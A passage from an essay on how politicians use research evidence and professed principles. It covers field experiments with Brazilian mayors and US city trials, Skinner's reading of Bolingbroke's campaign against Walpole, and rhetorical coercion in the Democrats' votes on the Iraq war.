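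The officials made mistakes, but not politically convenient ones. One American study had 38 times as many participants as another. The researchers calculated that an ideal reasoner would have given the larger study 38 times as much weight relative to their own opinion, but the officials gave it only about five times as much. People can use evidence poorly because they have a weak grasp of statistics, as well as because they wish to be right.

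The officials may have been polite to the researchers, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have felt pressure to respond to the studies. They also measured the new estimates within minutes, so the officials may have forgotten the numbers later that day. A change in what governments do would be better evidence.

### Telling mayors about a letter

The same researchers had already begun a larger experiment on actual policy. It concerned letters reminding people to pay their taxes, which several studies had found to increase payment. In Peru, for example, simple reminders raised payment by 10 per cent, and letters that also said most people pay on time raised it by 20 per cent.

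In late 2016 newly elected and re-elected mayors went to Brasília for a conference. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 attending mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on the letters. A presenter explained the research, showed a sample letter and handed out a summary. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned mayors and tax officials to ask whether their municipality sent reminders.

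In the uninvited group, 32 per cent of municipalities did. Hjort and colleagues estimated that attending the session raised this by 10 percentage points. Most invited mayors stayed away, so the rise across all those invited was only about 4 points. The researchers got the 10-point estimate by scaling this up, assuming that an invitation alone had no effect. The usual margin of error for that estimate runs from about zero to 21 points, so the true effect may be much smaller.

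This experiment is the closest to a proper test of removal for a real decision. Historians can only guess what Lyndon Johnson would have done without the Korean analogy, but here the researchers randomly chose which mayors to invite to hear the evidence. If every mayor had already settled on a tax policy and only wanted arguments for it, hearing about the research should have made no difference to whether the letters went out.

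It is less certain that the mayors were persuaded by the research itself. Some may have learned only that reminder letters existed, although about a third of municipalities already sent reminders. Others might have responded the same way if Harvard and Columbia, whose researchers had helped to organise the session, had simply recommended the letters. Two findings suggest that the content mattered. More than a year later, mayors who had attended, and their tax officials, had more accurate ideas of how well the letters work. The session also did not increase the use of financial rewards for paying tax, which might have happened if it had merely reminded mayors that tax collection was important.

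The mayors had already told the researchers that they wanted more revenue, and the research gave them a way to get it. One of their conclusions therefore came before the evidence, but that was not dishonest. A transport minister may be determined to keep a railway line open and still have an open mind about how to repair the embankment.

### Trials that worked and letters that stopped

A government that pays for its own trial should be especially ready to use the result. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that departments in 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that tests small changes in how governments communicate with people. In one trial, a city simplified the letter it sent to people with unpaid traffic fines.

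Conditions strongly favoured adopting the new messages. City staff helped to design them, lawyers had usually cleared them before the trial, and changing the wording cost little. On average, the new messages raised the response the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15 per cent. Yet cities later used a tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials (27 per cent).

How well the message had worked made little difference. A policy brief by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compares the actual results with the predictions of 118 forecasters, including researchers and government workers.

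| Result of the trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit, or harm | 11% | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Some benefit, but possibly chance | 23% | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Statistically significant benefit | 47% | 10 of 33 (30%) |

Whether the city was already sending a message before the trial predicted adoption far better than the differences shown in this table, so the table alone does not establish that city officials had made up their minds beforehand and run the trials for show. In 21 trials, the city had changed a message it was already sending, and it kept a new version in 14 (67 per cent). In the other 52, the city had created a message for the trial, and it used one again in only 6 (12 per cent). The forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points rather than 55.

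DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. A city that posts a tax notice every year already has staff, a mailing list and a date in the calendar, so it only has to replace the old text with the better version. After a trial of a new letter, somebody has to decide to send it again and find people to do it. Cities that failed to adopt a new message had stopped sending anything, rather than choosing different wording, even in two cases where the message had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

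The gap was nearly the same for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so postage was not the main reason for it. It also appeared within individual cities, so a few badly run ones are unlikely to explain it. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, the employees ranked support from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and reminders last.

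Evidence seemed to matter more when inertia was less of an obstacle. Among the trials of existing messages, cities adopted 45 per cent of those without a statistically significant benefit and 90 per cent of those with one. That comparison involves only 21 trials, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that officials didn't care what worked.

Department staff made most of these choices, so the study shows less about elected politicians than the Danish and Brazilian studies do. But it does show why a government that ignores good evidence may not have a hidden motive. These cities let useful letters lapse out of habit, just as Ernest Jones's doctors kept prescribing valerian.

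Inertia may have affected the Brazilian results too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs that the session on tax reminders had a larger effect in municipalities that were already sending letters. They warn that another model fits the data about as well.

### Why the results differ

The labels "public" and "private" in the Danish experiment connected a calculation about parents' satisfaction with schools to a decades-old argument between Danish parties. Councillors were also biased about roads, which are much less political than schools, so the labels probably mattered more than the service. By contrast, no party stands for or against reminding people to pay their taxes. Partisans sometimes respond to evidence even on divisive subjects. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, a study of citizens rather than politicians, cites several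 experiments in which people shifted their opinions towards information that contradicted them.

The researchers in Denmark and Brazil also measured different kinds of prior opinion. Baekgaard and colleagues asked which side councillors were on, while Hjort and colleagues asked officials to estimate a number. A mayor who lowers her estimate from 0.5 to 0.4 concedes very little and can still support the programme. The lack of confirmation bias in Brazil therefore doesn't contradict the Danish findings. If the Brazilian officials had read studies about handing nursery schools to private companies, they might have behaved more like the Danes.

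The form of the evidence may matter as much as the subject. The Danish councillors had to do their own arithmetic, so they could stop at the first number they liked, while the Brazilian officials saw the result. Real councillors usually have staff to work out percentages, so the Danish experiments may exaggerate how often politicians get simple facts wrong. But each Danish table had one correct answer. Evidence about a real reform seldom does, which leaves more room for motivated reasoning.

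Politicians might treat evidence more carefully when their decisions have real consequences. A Danish councillor faced none for giving a wrong answer about an imaginary school, whereas a mayor who ignores a good way of collecting taxes has less money to spend. But some consequences can discourage politicians from accepting evidence. If a councillor publicly admits that the private school is better, an opponent may quote the admission in the next election, and the experiment on justification suggests that experienced politicians have learned to consider that risk.

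Cost is another difference, though the American trials show that low cost alone does not get an idea adopted. Reminder letters are unusual because they are cheap, uncontroversial and profitable for the government that sends them. Hjort and colleagues accept that research might change fewer decisions where a policy is expensive or politically sensitive. Their officials did offer more lottery tickets for practical advice on running a children's programme when studies had raised their opinion of it, but giving up lottery tickets is a much smaller commitment than funding a programme from a municipal budget.

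The experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. A more direct test would be to give real evidence about private firms to a random half of the councils about to vote on hiring one, then compare the two groups' votes.

The Brazilian letters are a poor guide to decisions about war, because those decisions are contested, expensive and based on ambiguous evidence. Khong's archival evidence from 1965 suggests that private reasoning can shape even these decisions. But Johnson's advisers were reasoning from historical lessons they already believed, which is easier than accepting an unwelcome report.

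## Bolingbroke against Walpole: whether insincere principles explain anything

A politician who doesn't believe his own arguments may still have to act on them. The historian Quentin Skinner argued this in 1974, using Viscount Bolingbroke's campaign against the British government in the 1720s and 1730s. If Skinner was right, showing that a stated reason was a pretext does not settle whether it affected what the politician did.

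Sir Robert Walpole, a Whig, had led the government since 1721. Bolingbroke was a Tory who had been secretary of state under Queen Anne. He fled to France in 1715 and worked for some months for the exiled Stuart claimant to the throne. He came home after a pardon in 1723 but never regained his seat in the House of Lords. In December 1726 he and William Pulteney, a Whig who had quarrelled with Walpole, launched a newspaper, the *Craftsman*. They wrote for an awkward alliance of Tories and discontented Whigs.

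Bolingbroke and his allies attacked Walpole most persistently over the army, which he kept at about 18,000 men in the 1730s although the country was at peace, and over the number of "placemen", members of Parliament who held paid posts from the Crown. The complaints supported each other because the Bill of Rights of 1689 allowed a peacetime army only with Parliament's consent, and that consent was worth little if ministers were paying the members who gave it. Varela Suanzes, in *El debate constitucional británico en la primera mitad del siglo XVIII*, treats the quarrel as constitutional. Bolingbroke defended a mixed and balanced monarchy, while under Walpole the country was moving towards government by ministers who controlled the Commons.

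There are good reasons to doubt that Bolingbroke cared much about any of this. He opposed standing armies, yet according to EBSCO he had served Queen Anne as secretary of war. That is weak evidence of insincerity, because Britain was then fighting France, and someone can run an army in wartime and sincerely want to disband it afterwards. A letter he wrote in 1717 to his friend Sir William Wyndham about the Tory government of 1710 is more damaging. He admitted that "the principal spring of our actions" had been to get control of the state, keep it and reward their supporters, though he added that they had also wanted what they took to be the public good. The letter describes an earlier period, so it proves nothing about the *Craftsman*, but historians of modern presidents rarely find private admissions of this kind.

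### Cant or conviction

Lewis Namier, the most influential British political historian of the mid-twentieth century, would not have been surprised by the letter. In his best-known book, *The Structure of Politics at the Accession of George III* (1929), he explained the House of Commons by asking why each man wanted a seat and who helped him get it. Members wanted contracts, promotions, jobs for relatives or a position their families had always held. Namier gave little weight to what they said about liberty. In a later essay he compared political ideas to the libretto of an opera, often a poor one, and the emotions beneath them to the music.

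In *Moral principles and social change*, Skinner (2002) separated two claims in Namier's position. The first is that the principles politicians profess are rationalisations after the fact, which give their conduct a false air of morality. The second is that these principles therefore play no part in causing that conduct, so historians can leave them out of their explanations. Skinner noticed that Marxist historians, whom Namier despised, made much the same argument.

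Namier's own life is an awkward case for his theory. A review in The New York Review of Books of a book about him points out that he was passionately committed to a Jewish national home in Palestine, yet denied that ideas mattered in politics. He could have replied that his commitment was an emotion and that the arguments for it only put that emotion into words.

Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, replied in *George III and the Historians* (1957) that people hold ideas as well as interests, and that Namier's method could describe a politician's connections in detail without revealing what he was trying to do. Isaac Kramnick defended Bolingbroke in particular, arguing in 1968 that he spoke for country gentlemen who felt that bankers and stockbrokers were taking over their country, and that his nostalgia was real. Skjönsberg noted in *Internecine Discord* that Bolingbroke's contemporaries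 usually discussed parties in terms of belief, whereas modern historians have concentrated on organisation. Phillipson, in *Politics and politeness in the reigns of Anne and the early Hanoverians*, describes a deep controversy over how to define Britain's mixed monarchy, so people at the time had a real question to disagree about.

Butterfield was surely right that some politicians mean what they say. But this reply to Namier works only for politicians whose sincerity a historian can establish, which is hard to do for Bolingbroke. Butterfield also assumed, as Namier did, that a principle has to be sincere before it can explain anything.

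### Skinner's argument

Skinner rejected that assumption. He was willing to suppose, for the sake of argument, that Bolingbroke believed nothing he wrote. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Bolingbroke wanted to bring Walpole down, perhaps only because he wanted power.
2. Many people thought that organised opposition to the king's ministers was selfish or even disloyal, so he needed to make his opposition look legitimate.
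3. He could do so only by appealing to principles that his audience already accepted.
4. Those principles condemned some of Walpole's policies but not others.
5. He therefore had good reason to attack the policies they condemned, whether or not he cared about them.

If this is correct, the principles help to explain why Bolingbroke attacked the army and the placemen, but not why he opposed Walpole in the first place. Namier may have been right about the motive but missed part of the cause. In *Augustan party politics and Renaissance constitutional thought* (2002), a later version of his essay on Bolingbroke, Skinner wrote that earlier scholars had mostly got the facts right but fitted them into the wrong schemes of explanation.

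Bolingbroke's most important audience was Whig, and Whigs had an old argument against standing armies. When William III wanted to keep his army after making peace with France in 1697, Whig pamphleteers such as Walter Moyle wrote that a standing army was inconsistent with a free government. Parliament forced William to disband most of the army. Thirty years later, Bolingbroke could quote these principles against Walpole, who was a Whig himself.

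| Possible target | Could Bolingbroke attack it on principles that Whigs accepted? |
|---|---|
| The Hanoverian king's right to the throne | No. It would have been treason |
| The toleration of Protestants outside the Church of England | No. This was an old Tory grievance and would have split his alliance |
| The peacetime army | Yes. Whigs had attacked one in the 1690s |
| Placemen in the Commons | Yes. Members were supposed to keep watch on ministers |

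In 1714 Bolingbroke promoted a law to stop religious Dissenters from running schools. Later, in the *Craftsman*, he told readers that the old quarrels between Whigs and Tories were dead, and he gave up the campaign against Dissenters as well as the party rhetoric. He may have changed his mind, but he could not have led discontented Whigs against Walpole while continuing that campaign, because many Dissenters voted Whig.

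Bill Clinton used polls to find the words most likely to sell a health plan he already had, whereas Bolingbroke, on Skinner's account, started with the words and looked for policies to attack with them. Skinner told his interviewers Koikkalainen and Syrjämäki, in *On Encountering the Past*, that political advocates have to "tailor their projects to fit the evaluative language of their day". Accepted principles therefore limit what advocates can justify, and so what they can do.

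Walpole had done much the same himself. After leaving office in 1717, he spent three years in opposition, where he criticised the government's army. That was risky, because ministers liked to accuse the army's critics of being Jacobites, supporters of the exiled Stuarts. He ended up proposing more infantry and fewer dragoons, which would have saved a good deal of money without seeming to shrink the army. Sincere belief is unlikely to explain both his criticism of the army in opposition and his defence of it in office. But the need for legitimacy did shape his proposal, since he adjusted it until nobody could easily call it disloyal.

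A follower of Namier could reasonably answer that Bolingbroke chose these two issues because they appealed to his supporters' interests, and added the constitutional language on top. Landowners paid much of the cost of the army through the land tax, and country gentlemen resented seeing other people get the well-paid posts. The evidence does not rule out this explanation. Skinner would have to reply that a gentleman who just wanted lower taxes, or a post for a relative, still needed a respectable way of saying so. That is plausible, but it makes the principle one cause among several, and historians cannot know what would have happened in the 1730s without it.

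Richard Bourke, another historian of political thought, thinks that Skinner conceded too much to Namier. In Bourke (2020), *Max Weber and Anglophone Historiography*, he accepts that politicians often use principles as cover, but argues that principles also shape what people take their interests to be. Skinner had borrowed the sociologist Max Weber's example of Protestant businessmen in the early years of capitalism, and presented them as describing their pursuit of profit in religious terms to make it acceptable. Bourke replies that Weber thought their piety was real. They worked hard and reinvested their profits partly because they believed that success might be a sign of salvation, so religion had helped to form the interest it later justified.

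The objection is fair, and it applies to Bolingbroke's supporters too. A squire who had grown up believing that independence was the mark of a gentleman might refuse a government post that a purely selfish man would take. But Bourke's point does not refute Skinner's, because Skinner chose the case most favourable to Namier, that of a politician who believes nothing, and tried to show that principles matter even then.

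### When the principle doesn't limit anyone

Skinner's argument depends mostly on its fourth step. If the accepted principle had condemned nothing Walpole did, or everything, it could not explain why Bolingbroke chose to attack him over the army. "The public good" cannot explain such a choice, since a minister can cite it for raising an army and his rival for disbanding one.

The principle about standing armies was more definite than that, but still loose enough for Walpole to accept. He could say that Parliament voted for the army every year, that it was small by European standards, and that the Jacobites might invade. His writers defended placemen by arguing that without some royal influence in the Commons, the Commons would take over the whole constitution. Phillipson observes that there were no clear constitutional rules, and no general consensus, about how the branches of the mixed monarchy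 should relate to each other. So Walpole kept his army and his placemen until 1742, even though nearly everyone involved claimed to accept the same constitution.

The opposition also invoked liberty against a tax. In 1733 Walpole proposed collecting the duties on tobacco and wine through the excise, a system in which officials inspected goods in warehouses and shops. The opposition warned that large numbers of new officials would invade people's homes and then vote for the government. Walpole dropped the scheme after his majority in the Commons fell to 17. This was the opposition's greatest success, but a principle used against armies, pensions and tobacco duties begins to look like one that could be used against any unpopular policy.

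Skinner knew that politicians also try to change what principles mean, and he called those who do this "innovating ideologists". In his example, Protestant merchants extended the word "religious" to cover punctual and careful business habits. Bolingbroke tried something similar with party. Most people disapproved of parties, so he claimed that his was a "country party" acting for the nation rather than a faction, and in the 1730s he worked out a case for permanent, organised opposition. Redefinition has limits, because listeners have to recognise the old meaning in the new one. But a speaker who can stretch a word as far as he likes escapes the constraint on which Skinner's argument depends.

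It also matters who decides whether an action fits the principle. When Tony Blair was looking for a legal basis for war with Iraq in 2002, he could not simply cite regime change, but his own attorney-general had the last word in government on whether the disarmament argument was good enough. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters to be able to read a section of it or give a reasonable interpretation when somebody read it to them. The stated principle was competence, but local registrars decided which interpretations were reasonable and used that power to turn black citizens away.

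### What hypocrisy can cost

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster thought that pretending to be impartial could improve what politicians do. He had studied the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789, and in the 1990s he called this effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A delegate will persuade nobody by saying that his demand benefits him, so he has to present it as good for everyone. Elster argued that this changes the demand itself in two ways.

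The argument must not fit the speaker's interests too perfectly, or listeners will see through it. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are rich, and the rich want to keep the vote to themselves. A rule that only the rich may vote is obviously selfish, so they propose a literacy test and talk about informed citizens. All 200 of them can read, but so can 100 of the poor, so the rich now have to share the vote. They still outnumber the poor voters by two to one, so their hypocrisy has constrained them only a little. In Mississippi, a dishonest examiner could remove even that constraint by failing poor people who could read.

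A politician who has used a principle when it suited him will also look bad if he drops it when it doesn't. After Walpole fell in 1742, Pulteney accepted a peerage and the new ministers passed only a weak law against placemen. Pulteney's reputation never recovered. Armitage, in *A Patriot for Whom?*, describes how "patriotism" became an opposition slogan in the 1720s and later embarrassed the elder William Pitt, who did not live up to it in government. But embarrassment is a weaker constraint than Elster's phrase might suggest. Pitt went on governing, and the elder George Bush ended the Gulf War without removing Saddam Hussein, even though his speeches in 1990 had led Americans to expect it.

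Elster also recognised that public debate can make politicians more stubborn. The delegates in Philadelphia met behind closed doors, and James Madison later thought that this had left them free to change their minds. In Paris, delegates spoke in front of crowded galleries and found it harder to back down. Audiences may make politicians use better arguments but also make them less willing to listen to other people's, much as Danish councillors grew more biased when they expected to justify their answers.

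### Leaving an opponent without an answer

Bolingbroke's principles constrained Bolingbroke himself, but he hoped to use them against Walpole. In *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), the political scientists Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson asked when such an attempt succeeds. They called the result "rhetorical coercion", in which a speaker leaves an opponent with no reply the audience would accept, so the opponent gives way without changing his mind. Researchers can study this without guessing at anyone's sincerity, because they need to know only what was said and which replies the audience would accept.

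In their model, an opponent is coerced when he can neither dispute the terms of an argument nor accept them and dispute what follows from them. Walpole could do both. He accepted that standing armies might threaten liberty but denied that the existing one did, and his writers questioned whether a Parliament without placemen would be balanced at all. By this standard Bolingbroke never coerced him, except perhaps over the excise.

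Krebs and Jackson's main example was the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority in Israel. Israel has conscripted Druze men since 1956, but not most other Arab citizens. Druze leaders argued that people who served equally deserved equal treatment. Jewish politicians had long described military service as the mark of a full citizen, so they could hardly reject the principle, and they could not deny that the Druze had served. The government made concessions to the Druze that it did not make to other Arabs. Israeli leaders also had a strategic reason to make these concessions, since favouring the Druze helped divide the Arab minority. Many Druze villages stayed poor, which suggests that a government can lose an argument and still do much less than the argument requires.

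### Why leading Democrats did not oppose the case for war

Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz applied the idea to Iraq in *Fixing the Meaning of 9/11* (2007). In October 2002 the Senate voted 77 to 23 to authorise George W. Bush to use force. Democrats split 29 to 21 in favour, and John Kerry, John Edwards, Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden all voted yes. Krebs and Lobasz asked why so few of the party's leaders had challenged the basic case for war.

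They began with the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bush described the attacks as the work of evil people who hated American freedom, and called for a war on terror. He could have described them as a crime, or as a response to particular American policies, but his version quickly became the only one that a national politician could safely use. For more than ten years, presidents of both parties had also told Americans that Saddam was a uniquely evil dictator. Once leading Democrats had accepted that the country was at war with evil and that Saddam was evil, they had little left to say against removing him. They mostly argued about procedure, urging Bush to go to the United Nations, find more allies and take more time.

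The language constrained Bush much less. "Terror" and "evil" ruled out almost nothing he might want to do, so they fail the test that the standing-army principle partly passes. He also had the intelligence reports and could decide which threats to talk about. Skinner argues that a politician who needs legitimacy has to adjust his actions to the accepted language, but in 2002 Bush had largely created that language himself, and his opponents had to adjust to it.

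There are serious alternatives to this account. The simplest is that many Democrats believed Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, as Bill Clinton's administration had said in 1998. Senators who agreed with Bush did not need to be coerced. Democrats may also have feared the electoral consequences of voting against the war. In January 1991, only 10 Democratic senators voted for the Gulf War and 45 voted against it. The war then went well, and some who had opposed it regretted their votes. A Democrat who wanted to be president could have concluded that voting against a war was politically dangerous, whatever Bush said.

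Robert Shrum, a Democratic consultant, recalled in a 2007 memoir that Edwards had been sceptical about the war, and that Edwards's advisers told him he could not risk voting no. Edwards said that the intelligence had misled him. Shrum was writing after the war had gone badly, but if he was right, Edwards was afraid of voters. Krebs and Lobasz can answer that he was afraid because a no vote would have sounded like weakness in the face of evil, so the accepted language helped to create the electoral danger. These explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict a senator who has private doubts and votes yes.

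The dissenters are a better test. Most House Democrats voted against the war, as did Senator Edward Kennedy. Al Gore, the party's last presidential candidate, had attacked the policy in a speech that September. They suffered no obvious punishment, although none of them was running for president at the time. Public language evidently did not stop Democrats from opposing the war, but it may have had more influence on those who needed votes from the whole country.

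Bob Graham, the Democratic chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, accepted the war on terror and used it to argue against invading Iraq. He said Hezbollah and other terrorist groups were a more urgent danger, and proposed letting Bush use force against them. Graham ran for president the following year, so ambition did not stop him from voting against the war, and nobody could easily accuse him of being soft on terrorists. His Democratic colleagues could have used the same argument, but the Senate rejected his proposal by 88 votes to 10.
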